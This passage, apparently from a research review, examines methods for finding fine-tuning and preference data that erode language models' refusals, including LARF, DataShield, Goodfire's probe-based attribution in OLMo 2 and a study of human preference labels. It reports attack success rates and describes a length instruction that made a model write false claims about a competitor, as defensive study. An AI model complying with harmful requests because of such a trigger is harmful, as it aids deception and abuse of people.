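Finally, DataShield scores each record by its projection difference at the chosen layer. To avoid generating a response to every prompt, it replaces the activation of the model's own response with that of the prompt's last token. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca records this way took half an hour on one GPU, compared with ten minutes for LARF.

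Zhang and colleagues support the shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between the average score of a set of responses and GPT-4's rating of their compliance. However, those sets consisted of clear acceptances and refusals, including stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that". The correlation shows that the score can be used to separate acceptances from refusals, but not that the shortcut ranks ordinary answers in the same order as the full calculation.

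### Results after retraining

Both groups fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring records, the 1,000 lowest-scoring and 1,000 random ones. The table shows attack success rates (%) on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often comply with them.

| Method | Model | Dataset | Before training | Random | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 11.25 | 25.00 | 52.00 | 0.75 |
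| LARF | Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 11.25 | 55.25 | 79.25 | 7.50 |
| LARF | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 13.25 | 22.50 | 49.50 | 0.25 |
| LARF | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 13.25 | 54.00 | 84.00 | 3.75 |
| LARF | Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.25 | 27.50 | 44.50 | 0.25 |
| LARF | Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.25 | 50.50 | 83.75 | 9.50 |
| DataShield | Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.75 | 36.75 | 63.75 | 1.50 |
| DataShield | Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.75 | 37.00 | 91.00 | 2.00 |
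| DataShield | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.00 | 26.25 | 47.00 | 0.75 |
| DataShield | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.00 | 21.50 | 84.75 | 3.25 |
| DataShield | Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.50 | 26.25 | 45.50 | 0.00 |
| DataShield | Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.50 | 26.75 | 83.50 | 10.20 |

In every row, training on the highest-scoring records reduced the model's safety more than training on random ones, and training on the lowest-scoring records reduced it less. In ten of the twelve rows, the lowest-scoring records left the model safer than before. Some of that improvement may come from refusals in the data, which both scores would place near the bottom. He and colleagues removed refusals first, but the other two studies describe no such step.

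Random subsets of Dolly gave very different results in the two studies, for example 54.00% and 21.50% for Llama-3.1, so it's safer to compare methods within one study. When Zhang and colleagues ran LARF themselves, DataShield's highest-scoring records did more damage than LARF's in all six settings, by 0.25 to 13.25 percentage points.

These subsets show that the extremes of the ranking differ, but a developer would normally remove the worst records and train on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this filtering by drawing 10,000 records from each dataset and removing the 2,000 with the highest scores.

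| Model | Dataset | Before training | All 10,000 records | After removing 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 51.25 |

Filtering helped in every case, but only Llama-3 fine-tuned on Alpaca came close to its original safety. On Dolly, the filtered models still complied with about half or more of the harmful requests. The damage evidently comes from much of the dataset, and removing a fifth of the examples is not enough to prevent it.

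The study did not test random removal, but the results for GradSafe, a gradient-based method, partly make up for this. Removing the 2,000 records that GradSafe ranked highest lowered Llama-3.1's rate on Alpaca only from 61.75% to 58.25%, so having fewer records probably explains little of DataShield's improvement. The unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly match another method's results for Llama-3 to the second decimal on all three benchmarks, so one set is probably a copying error. The study also did not check whether models trained on the filtered data were still as useful.

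The LARF paper did check usefulness, on datasets for coding, medical questions and mathematics. With 2,000 of 10,000 records again removed, task scores stayed within about one percentage point of the random baseline. The safety gains were much smaller than on Alpaca and Dolly. The best results were on the coding data, where the attack success rate fell from 28.00% to 22.00% for Llama-3 and from 37.50% to 31.50% for Qwen2.5. On the mathematics data, it fell by 0.75 points for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 and stayed the same for Llama-3.1. On the medical data, filtering lowered the rate from 26.25% to 20.25% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 56.50% to 55.75% for Llama-3-70B.

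### How well the scores rank the middle of a dataset

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, retested LARF on records from across its ranking, not only the extremes. They trained a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 records, taken at intervals from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the ranking is reliable, the attack success rate should fall from each group to the next.

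| Model | Dataset | Group 1 (highest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 13.8 | 22.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 61.3 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 64.7 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 1.3 | 3.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
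| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 2.4 |

The rate never fell steadily across all five groups. LARF still separated the top group from the bottom group on Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, but it failed on Llama-2, where the middle groups did the most damage. He and colleagues' activation method did worse, and in two of the six settings its bottom group did more damage than its top group.

Two details of the retest may have worsened LARF's results. Wang and colleagues give its formula with dot products instead of cosine similarities, so the lengths of the activations may have affected the scores. For Llama-2, they also chose layer 11, the first layer they searched, so an earlier layer might have worked better. Even so, a developer who sets a cutoff in the middle of the ranking has little evidence that the records just above it are riskier than those just below.

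### Whether the model still recognises harm

A model that answers a harmful request may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues computed a second direction, for harmfulness, from the activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3's middle layers, this direction was nearly at right angles to the compliance direction, so the model appears to represent harmfulness and compliance separately.

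They then projected the DirectHarm4 prompts onto both directions before and after harmless fine-tuning. The harmfulness projection barely changed, while the compliance projection rose clearly from the middle layers onward. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained in separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of their activations. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful prompts but has become more likely to comply with them.

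The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The two projections have no common scale, so a larger change in one doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour. The separate clusters show that the activations still contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it to respond. A stronger test would be to remove the compliance direction from the fine-tuned model and check whether the refusals return.

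### Safety, length or format

The riskiest records tend to have long answers. Among the 1,000 Alpaca records that LARF ranked highest for Llama-3, 516 had point-by-point answers, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 across the dataset. Answers in this top 1,000 averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the dataset and 47 for the lowest-ranked records. DataShield's highest-scoring Dolly records also had long answers, and many were brainstorming tasks or open-ended questions. Its lowest-scoring records were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage.

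One explanation is that the scores mainly measure length and format. Both methods compare refusals with compliant answers to harmful requests, and Li and colleagues note that refusals are typically short. A direction built from that contrast could partly track length, regardless of whether the content is safe.

He et al. ran the most informative controls, all with 100 Alpaca records and Llama-2. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen records that asked for lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, compared with 13.0% for random records of any kind. Rewriting the answers in a random set of records as lists raised the rate to 55.5%, so the list format itself causes much of the increase. They suggest that training on lists teaches the model to start with something like "1. The first step is" instead of an apology.

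Format doesn't explain everything, since records chosen by activations reached 71.0%. Longer answers aren't always riskier either. Random maths records, many with very short answers, gave 56.3%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that random records with answers of only a few tokens also weakened Llama-2's refusals.

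LARF's comparison of layers is weaker evidence that the score captures more than style. The choice of layer affected how much damage the selected records did, even though a record's length and format are the same at every layer. Neither LARF nor DataShield was compared with a ranking by length or list format alone, or tested on records of matched length, so it's unclear how much the activations add to a simple rule about style.

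Some of the flagged records are also somewhat harmful. One of DataShield's highest-scoring Dolly examples asks how to trick a parent into believing a child is too sick for school, and the answer explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb. Another asks for quick ways to lose all one's money. Removing such records may have little effect on the model's usefulness, but removing most long answers to open-ended questions could reduce it.

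### What moderation filters miss

The LARF and DataShield papers both state that moderation filters miss these records because the filters look for openly harmful content. Qi and colleagues had already found that filters missed much of the openly harmful content too, with OpenAI's moderation tool flagging only 21 of 100 such answers.

The results of DataShield's own experiments are more mixed. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ranked the records by the probability of being unsafe that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, assigned to each. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4 after training on 1,000 Dolly records.

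| Training records | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.00 | 21.50 | 26.75 |
| Llama Guard, highest | 82.50 | 40.75 | 80.00 |
| Llama Guard, lowest | 66.75 | 55.25 | 51.00 |
| DataShield, highest | 91.00 | 84.75 | 83.50 |
| DataShield, lowest | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.20 |

For Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, the records that Llama Guard ranked highest did nearly as much damage as those DataShield ranked highest. A filter that removes only records above a fixed threshold might let them through, but ranking records by the classifier's probabilities can still find them. Llama Guard was much worse at finding safe records. The records it ranked lowest did more damage than random ones in all three models, and in Llama-3.1 they did more damage than the records it ranked highest.

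A different text-based score did better than LARF in Wang and colleagues' retest. They ranked records with a reward model trained to rate the safety of responses, which doesn't use the activations of the model being fine-tuned. The attack success rate differed between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked groups by an average of 43.8 percentage points, compared with 33.8 for LARF.

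## Tracing a learned harm to mislabelled preference pairs

LARF and DataShield score the data before training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri instead started from one harm in a finished model and searched for the examples that caused it. The harm arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, a model whose preference data and intermediate checkpoints are public, whereas most tests of data attribution use faults that researchers planted.

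### A harm that appears with formatting instructions

When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, OLMo 2 7B refused both before DPO (the SFT model) and after it. Xiao and Aranguri then added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request. The SFT model still refused in all 100 attempts, but the DPO model wrote the message in 95 of 100. Xiao and Aranguri call the added instruction a distractor because it does not make the request less harmful.

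They measured the effect on 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a text search to find prompts that ended in a constraint on length, tone or format, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to pick out those with a harmful request. They then generated 100 responses to each prompt and had GPT-5-mini score them. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply from the SFT model to the DPO model, but only when the distractor was present. The rise was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

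A developer could easily have missed this, because the 7B model's average on Ai2's standard safety tests fell only from 94.6 to 93.7 over the same stage of training. Xiao and Aranguri found the problem because they noticed the pattern in the LMSYS prompts.

### Matching the behaviour to training pairs

The method represents the change in behaviour and each preference pair as vectors in the same activation space, then measures how closely they align:

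1. Collect prompts that the SFT model refuses and the DPO model answers harmfully.
2. Run both responses to each prompt through the SFT model, and average the activations over each response's tokens.
3. Subtract the SFT response's average from the DPO response's average, then average these differences over all the prompts. The result is the behaviour vector.
4. Run the chosen and rejected responses of each training pair through the same SFT model. The chosen response's average minus the rejected response's average is the data vector.
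5. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their data vectors and the behaviour vector.

In symbols, where a(x, y) is the average activation of response y to prompt x in the SFT model,

b = average of [a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT)] over the collected prompts

d = a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

The SFT model processes all the responses, including those the DPO model wrote, so the vectors reflect differences between the texts rather than between the two models' parameters.

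Suppose the behaviour vector is (3, 4). The table shows three made-up pairs.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Data vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complies with a harmful request | Refuses it | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| B | Refuses a harmful request | Complies with it | (−4, −3) | −0.96 |
| C | Long answer to a harmless question | Short answer | (8, −6) | 0 |

Pair A would push the model towards the harmful behaviour and pair B would push it away. Pair C has the longest data vector, but it scores zero because its two responses differ in a way unrelated to that behaviour. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its data vector, so swapping A's labels would move it from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

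The data vector resembles the projection difference but uses the rejected response instead of the model's own answer. This suits DPO, which trains on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. It also saves computing time, because the model doesn't have to generate a new answer to every training prompt.

To collect prompts for the behaviour vector, the researchers had xAI's Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, then added one to three distractors to each from a pool of 12. They generated 100 responses from each checkpoint, with and without the distractors, and had GPT-5-mini score them for toxicity. They kept a prompt only if the DPO model gave a toxic response with the distractors and the other three combinations of checkpoint and prompt version scored zero. About 2% of the prompts, 150 in total, met this condition.

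To test the behaviour vector, the researchers added it to the SFT model's activations at layers 16 to 26. The effect was strongest at layers 19 and 20, and they used layer 20 for the ranking. Steering there made the SFT model comply with many more harmful requests that included a distractor, but hardly changed its responses to those without one. The vector therefore seems more specific than a general direction for compliance. The steering test used the same 120 prompts as the later retraining tests, so the choice of layer may have slightly favoured the probe in those tests.

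### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

For each edit to the preference data, Xiao and Aranguri reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint and compared the resulting model with one retrained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful responses | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change in maths or instruction following |
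| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small loss on GSM8K, the school maths test |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset. Removing or swapping them also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The effect on harmful responses held when the researchers added two randomly chosen distractors from a more varied pool, but they tested this on only ten prompts.

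Swapping did more than removing, as one would expect. At the start of DPO, a pair with swapped labels pushes the model as hard as before but in the opposite direction, while a removed pair doesn't push it at all, so swapping changes the pair's initial effect by twice as much. This reversal may also have contributed to the loss on GSM8K. Some of the 30,000 chosen responses were probably better for reasons unrelated to harm, and swapping the labels trains the model to prefer the worse response in those pairs.

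For the last edit, the researchers calculated what share of each source model's chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, and picked the four models with the highest shares. They did this with rankings from the probe, a variant of the probe and two versions of an LLM judge, and each of the four rankings gave a different set of models. The best result, 84%, came from the variant, which compares a training pair with each of the 150 prompts separately and keeps the highest similarity, so it can find a pair that closely matches one instance of the behaviour but not the average.

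Dropping whole source models is much less targeted. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 139,000, would contain a response from at least one of the four. The 84% figure is also the best of four attempts. The result still suggests that a developer could fix part of the problem by choosing different models to write the responses, without judging individual pairs.

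All these results depend on GPT-5-mini, which helped select the prompts for the behaviour vector and the test, then scored the retrained models. If it regularly misclassifies a certain kind of harmless response as harmful, the same error could affect both the vector and the measured improvement. Human ratings of a sample of the responses, or a second judge model, would show how much this matters.

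### Comparison with an LLM judge and a gradient method

Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the dataset in two other ways. First, they had GPT-5-mini score the toxicity of each response from 0 to 100, and they ranked pairs by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Second, they adapted LESS, which compares the gradients of training examples with those of examples that show the target behaviour. This method used the same 150 prompts as the probe.

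Removing or swapping 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses the most when the probe chose the pairs. At the smallest edit size, a few thousand pairs, removal worked better when the LLM judge or the gradient method chose them. This may be because the behaviour vector is an average, so the pairs that match it most closely may not be the ones that most affect any particular request. The probe variant's success in choosing source models is consistent with this explanation.

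The LLM judge may have ranked the pairs less well because its prompt covered only toxicity. The researchers tried a second prompt that also covered how closely a response followed instructions on style and format, but this did not reduce the harmful behaviour any further. GPT-5-mini served as both the LLM judge and the final evaluator. This should, if anything, have favoured the LLM judge, so it is unlikely to explain the probe's advantage at the largest size.

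Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the LLM judge. The probe took 12 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and the gradient method took 128 hours. The judge's cost was the API fee for GPT-5-mini.

These figures exclude the cost of building the behaviour vector. Finding the 150 prompts meant generating and scoring 3.2 million responses, 100 for each combination of 8,000 requests, two checkpoints and two conditions. The LLM judge scored about 756,000 responses for $500, so scoring 3.2 million at the same price per response would cost about $2,100, or less if the responses were shorter. The gradient method needs the same prompts, so the probe is still cheaper than that method. For a single audit, though, the LLM judge may well have been the cheapest of the three. Fewer responses per request might also have been enough to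 find the 150 prompts.

Aranguri works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in these methods. The company is adding tools for auditing datasets to Silico, its platform for designing models. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, which Aranguri co-wrote, Goodfire invites developers to sign up for early access. Xiao took part in the study through SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. The model and the preference data are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

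Rosser and Lee tested a related score on supervised fine-tuning data, which has no rejected responses. They instead ran the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted the activations. They then compared this change with the average change on prompts that bring out the behaviour. On their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, filtering by this score lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 6.1%. Random removal did much worse, their probe did better, and filtering with an LLM judge lowered the rate to zero.

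The harm in OLMo 2 is a change in refusals. Refusal is also the main behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reduce by filtering ordinary SFT data, so the OLMo 2 results may not carry over to traits such as flattery or political bias.

### Whether the labels are wrong

Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. In all five of the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a request and the rejected response refused it. The requests were for

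- a comic trading card that humiliates a real American football player
- a story about a television character bathing nude
- a sexually explicit story about a pirate captain and his captives
- a poem mocking a public figure's appearance
- a sexually explicit story about Shrek, the animated ogre.

Developers would disagree about which of these requests to allow. Many would allow the mocking poem, some would allow explicit fiction between adults, and fewer would allow sexual content about captives or crude jokes about a named athlete. For a developer who permits a request, the pair's label is correct, because a good answer is better than an unnecessary refusal.

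Swapping the preferred and rejected responses can't show whether the original labels were wrong, because training the model to prefer refusals would probably make it refuse more either way. The retraining tests show that the flagged pairs contributed to the harmful behaviour, but a pair can be correctly labelled under a developer's content policy and still have a harmful side effect. Here, training on crude fiction may have made the model more willing to write false claims about a competitor. To find labelling errors, people would have to check a sample of the flagged pairs against a written policy.

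The lowest-ranked pairs include clearer mistakes in the other direction. One prompt asked for a sarcastic, angry critique of the inconsistencies in a children's television show. The chosen response refused, saying sarcasm is not appropriate or productive, while the rejected response contained the critique. Another chosen response refused to write a scene for a police anime because one character was a man in women's clothes. Most developers would probably want both labels swapped, but an audit that edits only the top of the ranking doesn't change them. Leaving such labels in the data may have contributed to the extra refusals of harmless requests after retraining.

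The labels are also inconsistent. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, a poem that mocks a public figure is labelled as the better response, while in another, a refusal to write exaggerated insults about an annoying person is. Whatever a developer's policy on insults, at least one of these labels is hard to defend.

Ai2's labelling method may explain much of this. OLMo 2 followed the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), in which four models answer each prompt and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. None of the four criteria measures whether the answer is harmful. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the other three.

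Under those criteria, an answer that complies with a harmful request can easily score higher than a refusal. A formatting instruction, such as a request for under 50 words, may widen the gap because an answer that follows it earns marks for doing so, while a refusal may not. That would explain why the trained model complies mainly when such an instruction is present, although the researchers did not test this. It would also mean that GPT-4o often graded as instructed and that the criteria were at fault. Adding a criterion for harm and regrading the responses could then correct many labels without the need to find the affected pairs one by one.

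Ai2 used a similar procedure for its next generation of models, Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), GPT-4.1 graded the responses with UltraFeedback's grading prompts. UltraFeedback is the dataset on which the *Tulu 3* pipeline is based. The rejected response was now the lowest-graded of the four instead of a random one. If the criteria give refusals low marks, this change would place refusals on the rejected side more often. Goodfire later found an increase in harmful compliance in Olmo 3. Ai2 describes this increase as a safety regression and traces part of it to pairs whose preferred response complied.

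### Searching for behaviours that nobody has named

The ranking depends on someone noticing the harm first, so Xiao and Aranguri also tried a version that starts from random samples. They took ordinary prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and calculated a behaviour vector for each from the SFT and DPO models' responses. They then calculated data vectors for random training pairs and measured the cosine similarity between every behaviour vector and every data vector.

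This produces a large table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. To find patterns, they reordered the rows and columns with Ward's method, a standard clustering technique that starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that add the least variation within groups when combined. Prompts on which the model changed in similar ways end up next to each other, as do training pairs that teach similar differences. People then read the prompts and pairs in each cluster to find what they have in common.

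Some clusters showed changes that are probably harmless, such as different formatting and longer greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The training pairs in one of these clusters rewarded compliance, as expected, but those in the other rewarded refusal and should have taught the model to refuse. Pairs that rewarded compliance evidently had more influence on how the model responded to these prompts.

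The second case also shows why an auditor can't treat a cluster as a list of harmful examples. Its pairs concern the same contrast between refusing and complying, but deleting them would remove examples that discourage the behaviour. The auditor has to check the sign of the similarity as well as its size, and would still need to retrain the model to confirm that the pairs had an effect.

The clusters were also less specific than the behaviour the researchers already knew about, because they mixed harmful requests that had a distractor with harmful requests that had none. Someone reading them could have learned that DPO had made the model more compliant, but might not have realised that a short formatting instruction was enough to trigger the harmful compliance. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have revealed this. They suggest that future work could address the problem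 by interpreting the clusters automatically.

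## Finding unintended patterns in human preference labels

In the clustering experiment on OLMo 2, people had to read each group of training pairs to work out what the pairs had in common. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automates much of that reading. Its method lists how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request", and estimates how each difference changes a response's chance of being preferred. An auditor can start with only the dataset, without having suspected a fault or seen a model misbehave.

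They analysed seven public datasets. Arena consists of votes from a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, the Reddit data consists of comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the Tulu 3 data comes from the recipe that OLMo 2 followed. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because those labels could depend mostly on correctness, which their method probably can't detect. An auditor looking for wrong labels on maths problems would need another method.

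### From pairs of responses to named features

The method starts with text embeddings. A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

1. Compute an embedding of each response with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers, and subtract response B's embedding from response A's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A positive value means that response A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.
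3. Show GPT-5 five pairs with high values of a feature and have it describe the difference. Repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions.
4. Have GPT-5-mini apply each description to 300 new pairs, marking which response fits it better. Keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.
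5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the feature, while controlling for the difference in length.

The embedding model is separate from the model that a developer plans to train. This simplifies the audit, because it requires no access to the trained model's weights and one analysis applies to every model trained on the data. But the result describes only the dataset. Unlike the projection difference, it can't account for what a particular model would have written anyway, and features taken from the trained model itself are better suited to predicting what that model will learn. The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with an open embedding model, they got very similar features.

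On average, 19.6 of the 32 features received a description that passed the check. Using the embedding's own dimensions instead of an SAE gave 12.7, and principal components, a standard way to summarise vectors, gave 4.9. The check is not very strict, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33.

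The Arena results show that a short description of a feature can leave out a lot. Responses described as having "no sexual or intimate roleplay/descriptions" won much less often, yet a feature described as producing explicit content instead of refusing had almost no effect. If both descriptions were complete, the two effects should be roughly equal in size and opposite in direction. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading response pairs with a range of feature values.

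### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators prefer

Steps 1 to 4 find a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, without using the labels. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer politeness, however many there are. Step 5 finds the expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the annotators' choices.

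PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with an instruction to express diverse values. Those responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer could run the first four steps before paying for labels, and generate new responses if the existing ones don't vary in the intended way.

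For expressed preferences, the regression is

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Both z and ℓ are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose β = 0.4. Raising z by one standard deviation then multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.4, or about 1.49. If A had an even chance, its odds rise from 1 to 1.49 and its probability from 50% to about 60%. If A already had an 80% chance, its odds rise from 4 to about 6 and its probability to only 86%.

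Because this effect depends on the starting point, the researchers also report a change in win rate. This is response A's predicted win rate when A shows more of the feature, minus A's predicted win rate when B does, with length held constant. They shuffled the order of the responses, so a change of −31 percentage points means the response with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the time and the other roughly 65%.

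### How much of the labels the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how well the 32 features together predict which response annotators chose. For comparison, they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 as a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score each response. The last column gives the features' improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's improvement.

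| Dataset | AUROC, 32 features | AUROC, reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The short list of features captures nearly everything the reward model learned from Arena but misses most of what it learned from HH-RLHF, so an auditor shouldn't treat the HH-RLHF list as a full account of what a model would learn from that dataset. The list may miss so much partly because the embeddings cover only the responses. Adding information about how each response relates to its prompt raised the AUROC of a classifier on the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, a larger gain than on most of the data.

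Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, which the method never used. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether an explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The difference is large, but GPT-5 was instructed to count a match even if the annotator liked something the feature was described as avoiding. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the features are relevant than that the direction of their effects is correct. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

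### Datasets with conflicting preferences

Annotators across the datasets preferred direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset. The researchers estimate that 18% of that dataset's annotators prefer paragraphs, so an average like this can hide disagreement.

Most other preferences varied from one dataset to another, including those about harmful requests:

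| Dataset | What the response does | Share of pairs | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | 15% | +10 |

Arena voters penalised refusals, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalised compliance. The comparison is inexact because each dataset has its own SAE and mix of requests. Still, in most of the Arena pairs with the highest values, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other gave an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Arena voters also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, and this persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

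The Tulu 3 result is consistent with the harm that Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2. It is weaker evidence than the results in the other three rows, because this feature has one of the weakest relations to the labels in the study's full list.

To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues wrote twelve general descriptions and had GPT-5-mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate in Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Annotators preferred an informal tone in Arena, but in PRISM it lowered the win rate, and this was the largest effect of any of the twelve descriptions there.

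Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. If one dataset rewards refusals and another penalises them, the two may cancel out, or the result may depend on which has more pairs or more similar prompts. The study did not test this by training models on mixtures, but it gives developers a reason to compare what datasets reward and penalise before combining them.

### A misleading penalty for sustainability

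In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, possibly because the annotators disliked answers that changed the subject. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response told them to put sustainability first and consider renting or buying second-hand. Another losing response answered a beginner's question about building a website by recommending a host that uses renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

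Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty, since the size of the penalty also varied with annotators' politics and country. The regression controls only for length, so it can't settle this. Responses that lecture about sustainability often fail to answer the question directly, and direct answers had a 36-point advantage in the same dataset. The ten strongest features in Community Alignment all remained statistically significant when included together in one regression, so their overlap doesn't fully explain any of them. A proper test would add or remove a remark about sustainability in otherwise identical responses, on both relevant and irrelevant prompts, and collect new labels.

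The annotators' reasons matter less for predicting what a model will learn, since a model can also learn spurious patterns. A reward model trained on these pairs might penalise sustainability even when someone asks how to reduce their household's emissions. More data of the same kind may not help. In the robotics experiments of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard methods improved only slightly with more preference labels because the extra examples reinforced the same spurious features. Adding people's stated reasons for their choices helped, even when three-quarters of the pairs had no stated reason.

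Estimating one feature at a time can also miss patterns. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), sentiment and politeness barely correlated with which response people chose (about 0.02 and −0.01). Such features still helped a reward model when it could combine them with others. An auditor who discards every feature with a small coefficient might therefore miss part of what a model will learn.

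### Swapping 1,000 labels in Arena

To test whether they could use the refusal feature to repair the data, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the Arena pairs with the highest feature values and trained a new reward model. They evaluated it on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a reward model must give the best of four responses the highest score, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

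The reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions without any swaps and 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, did not change by a statistically significant amount. The two Arena releases contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small number of labels had a large effect.

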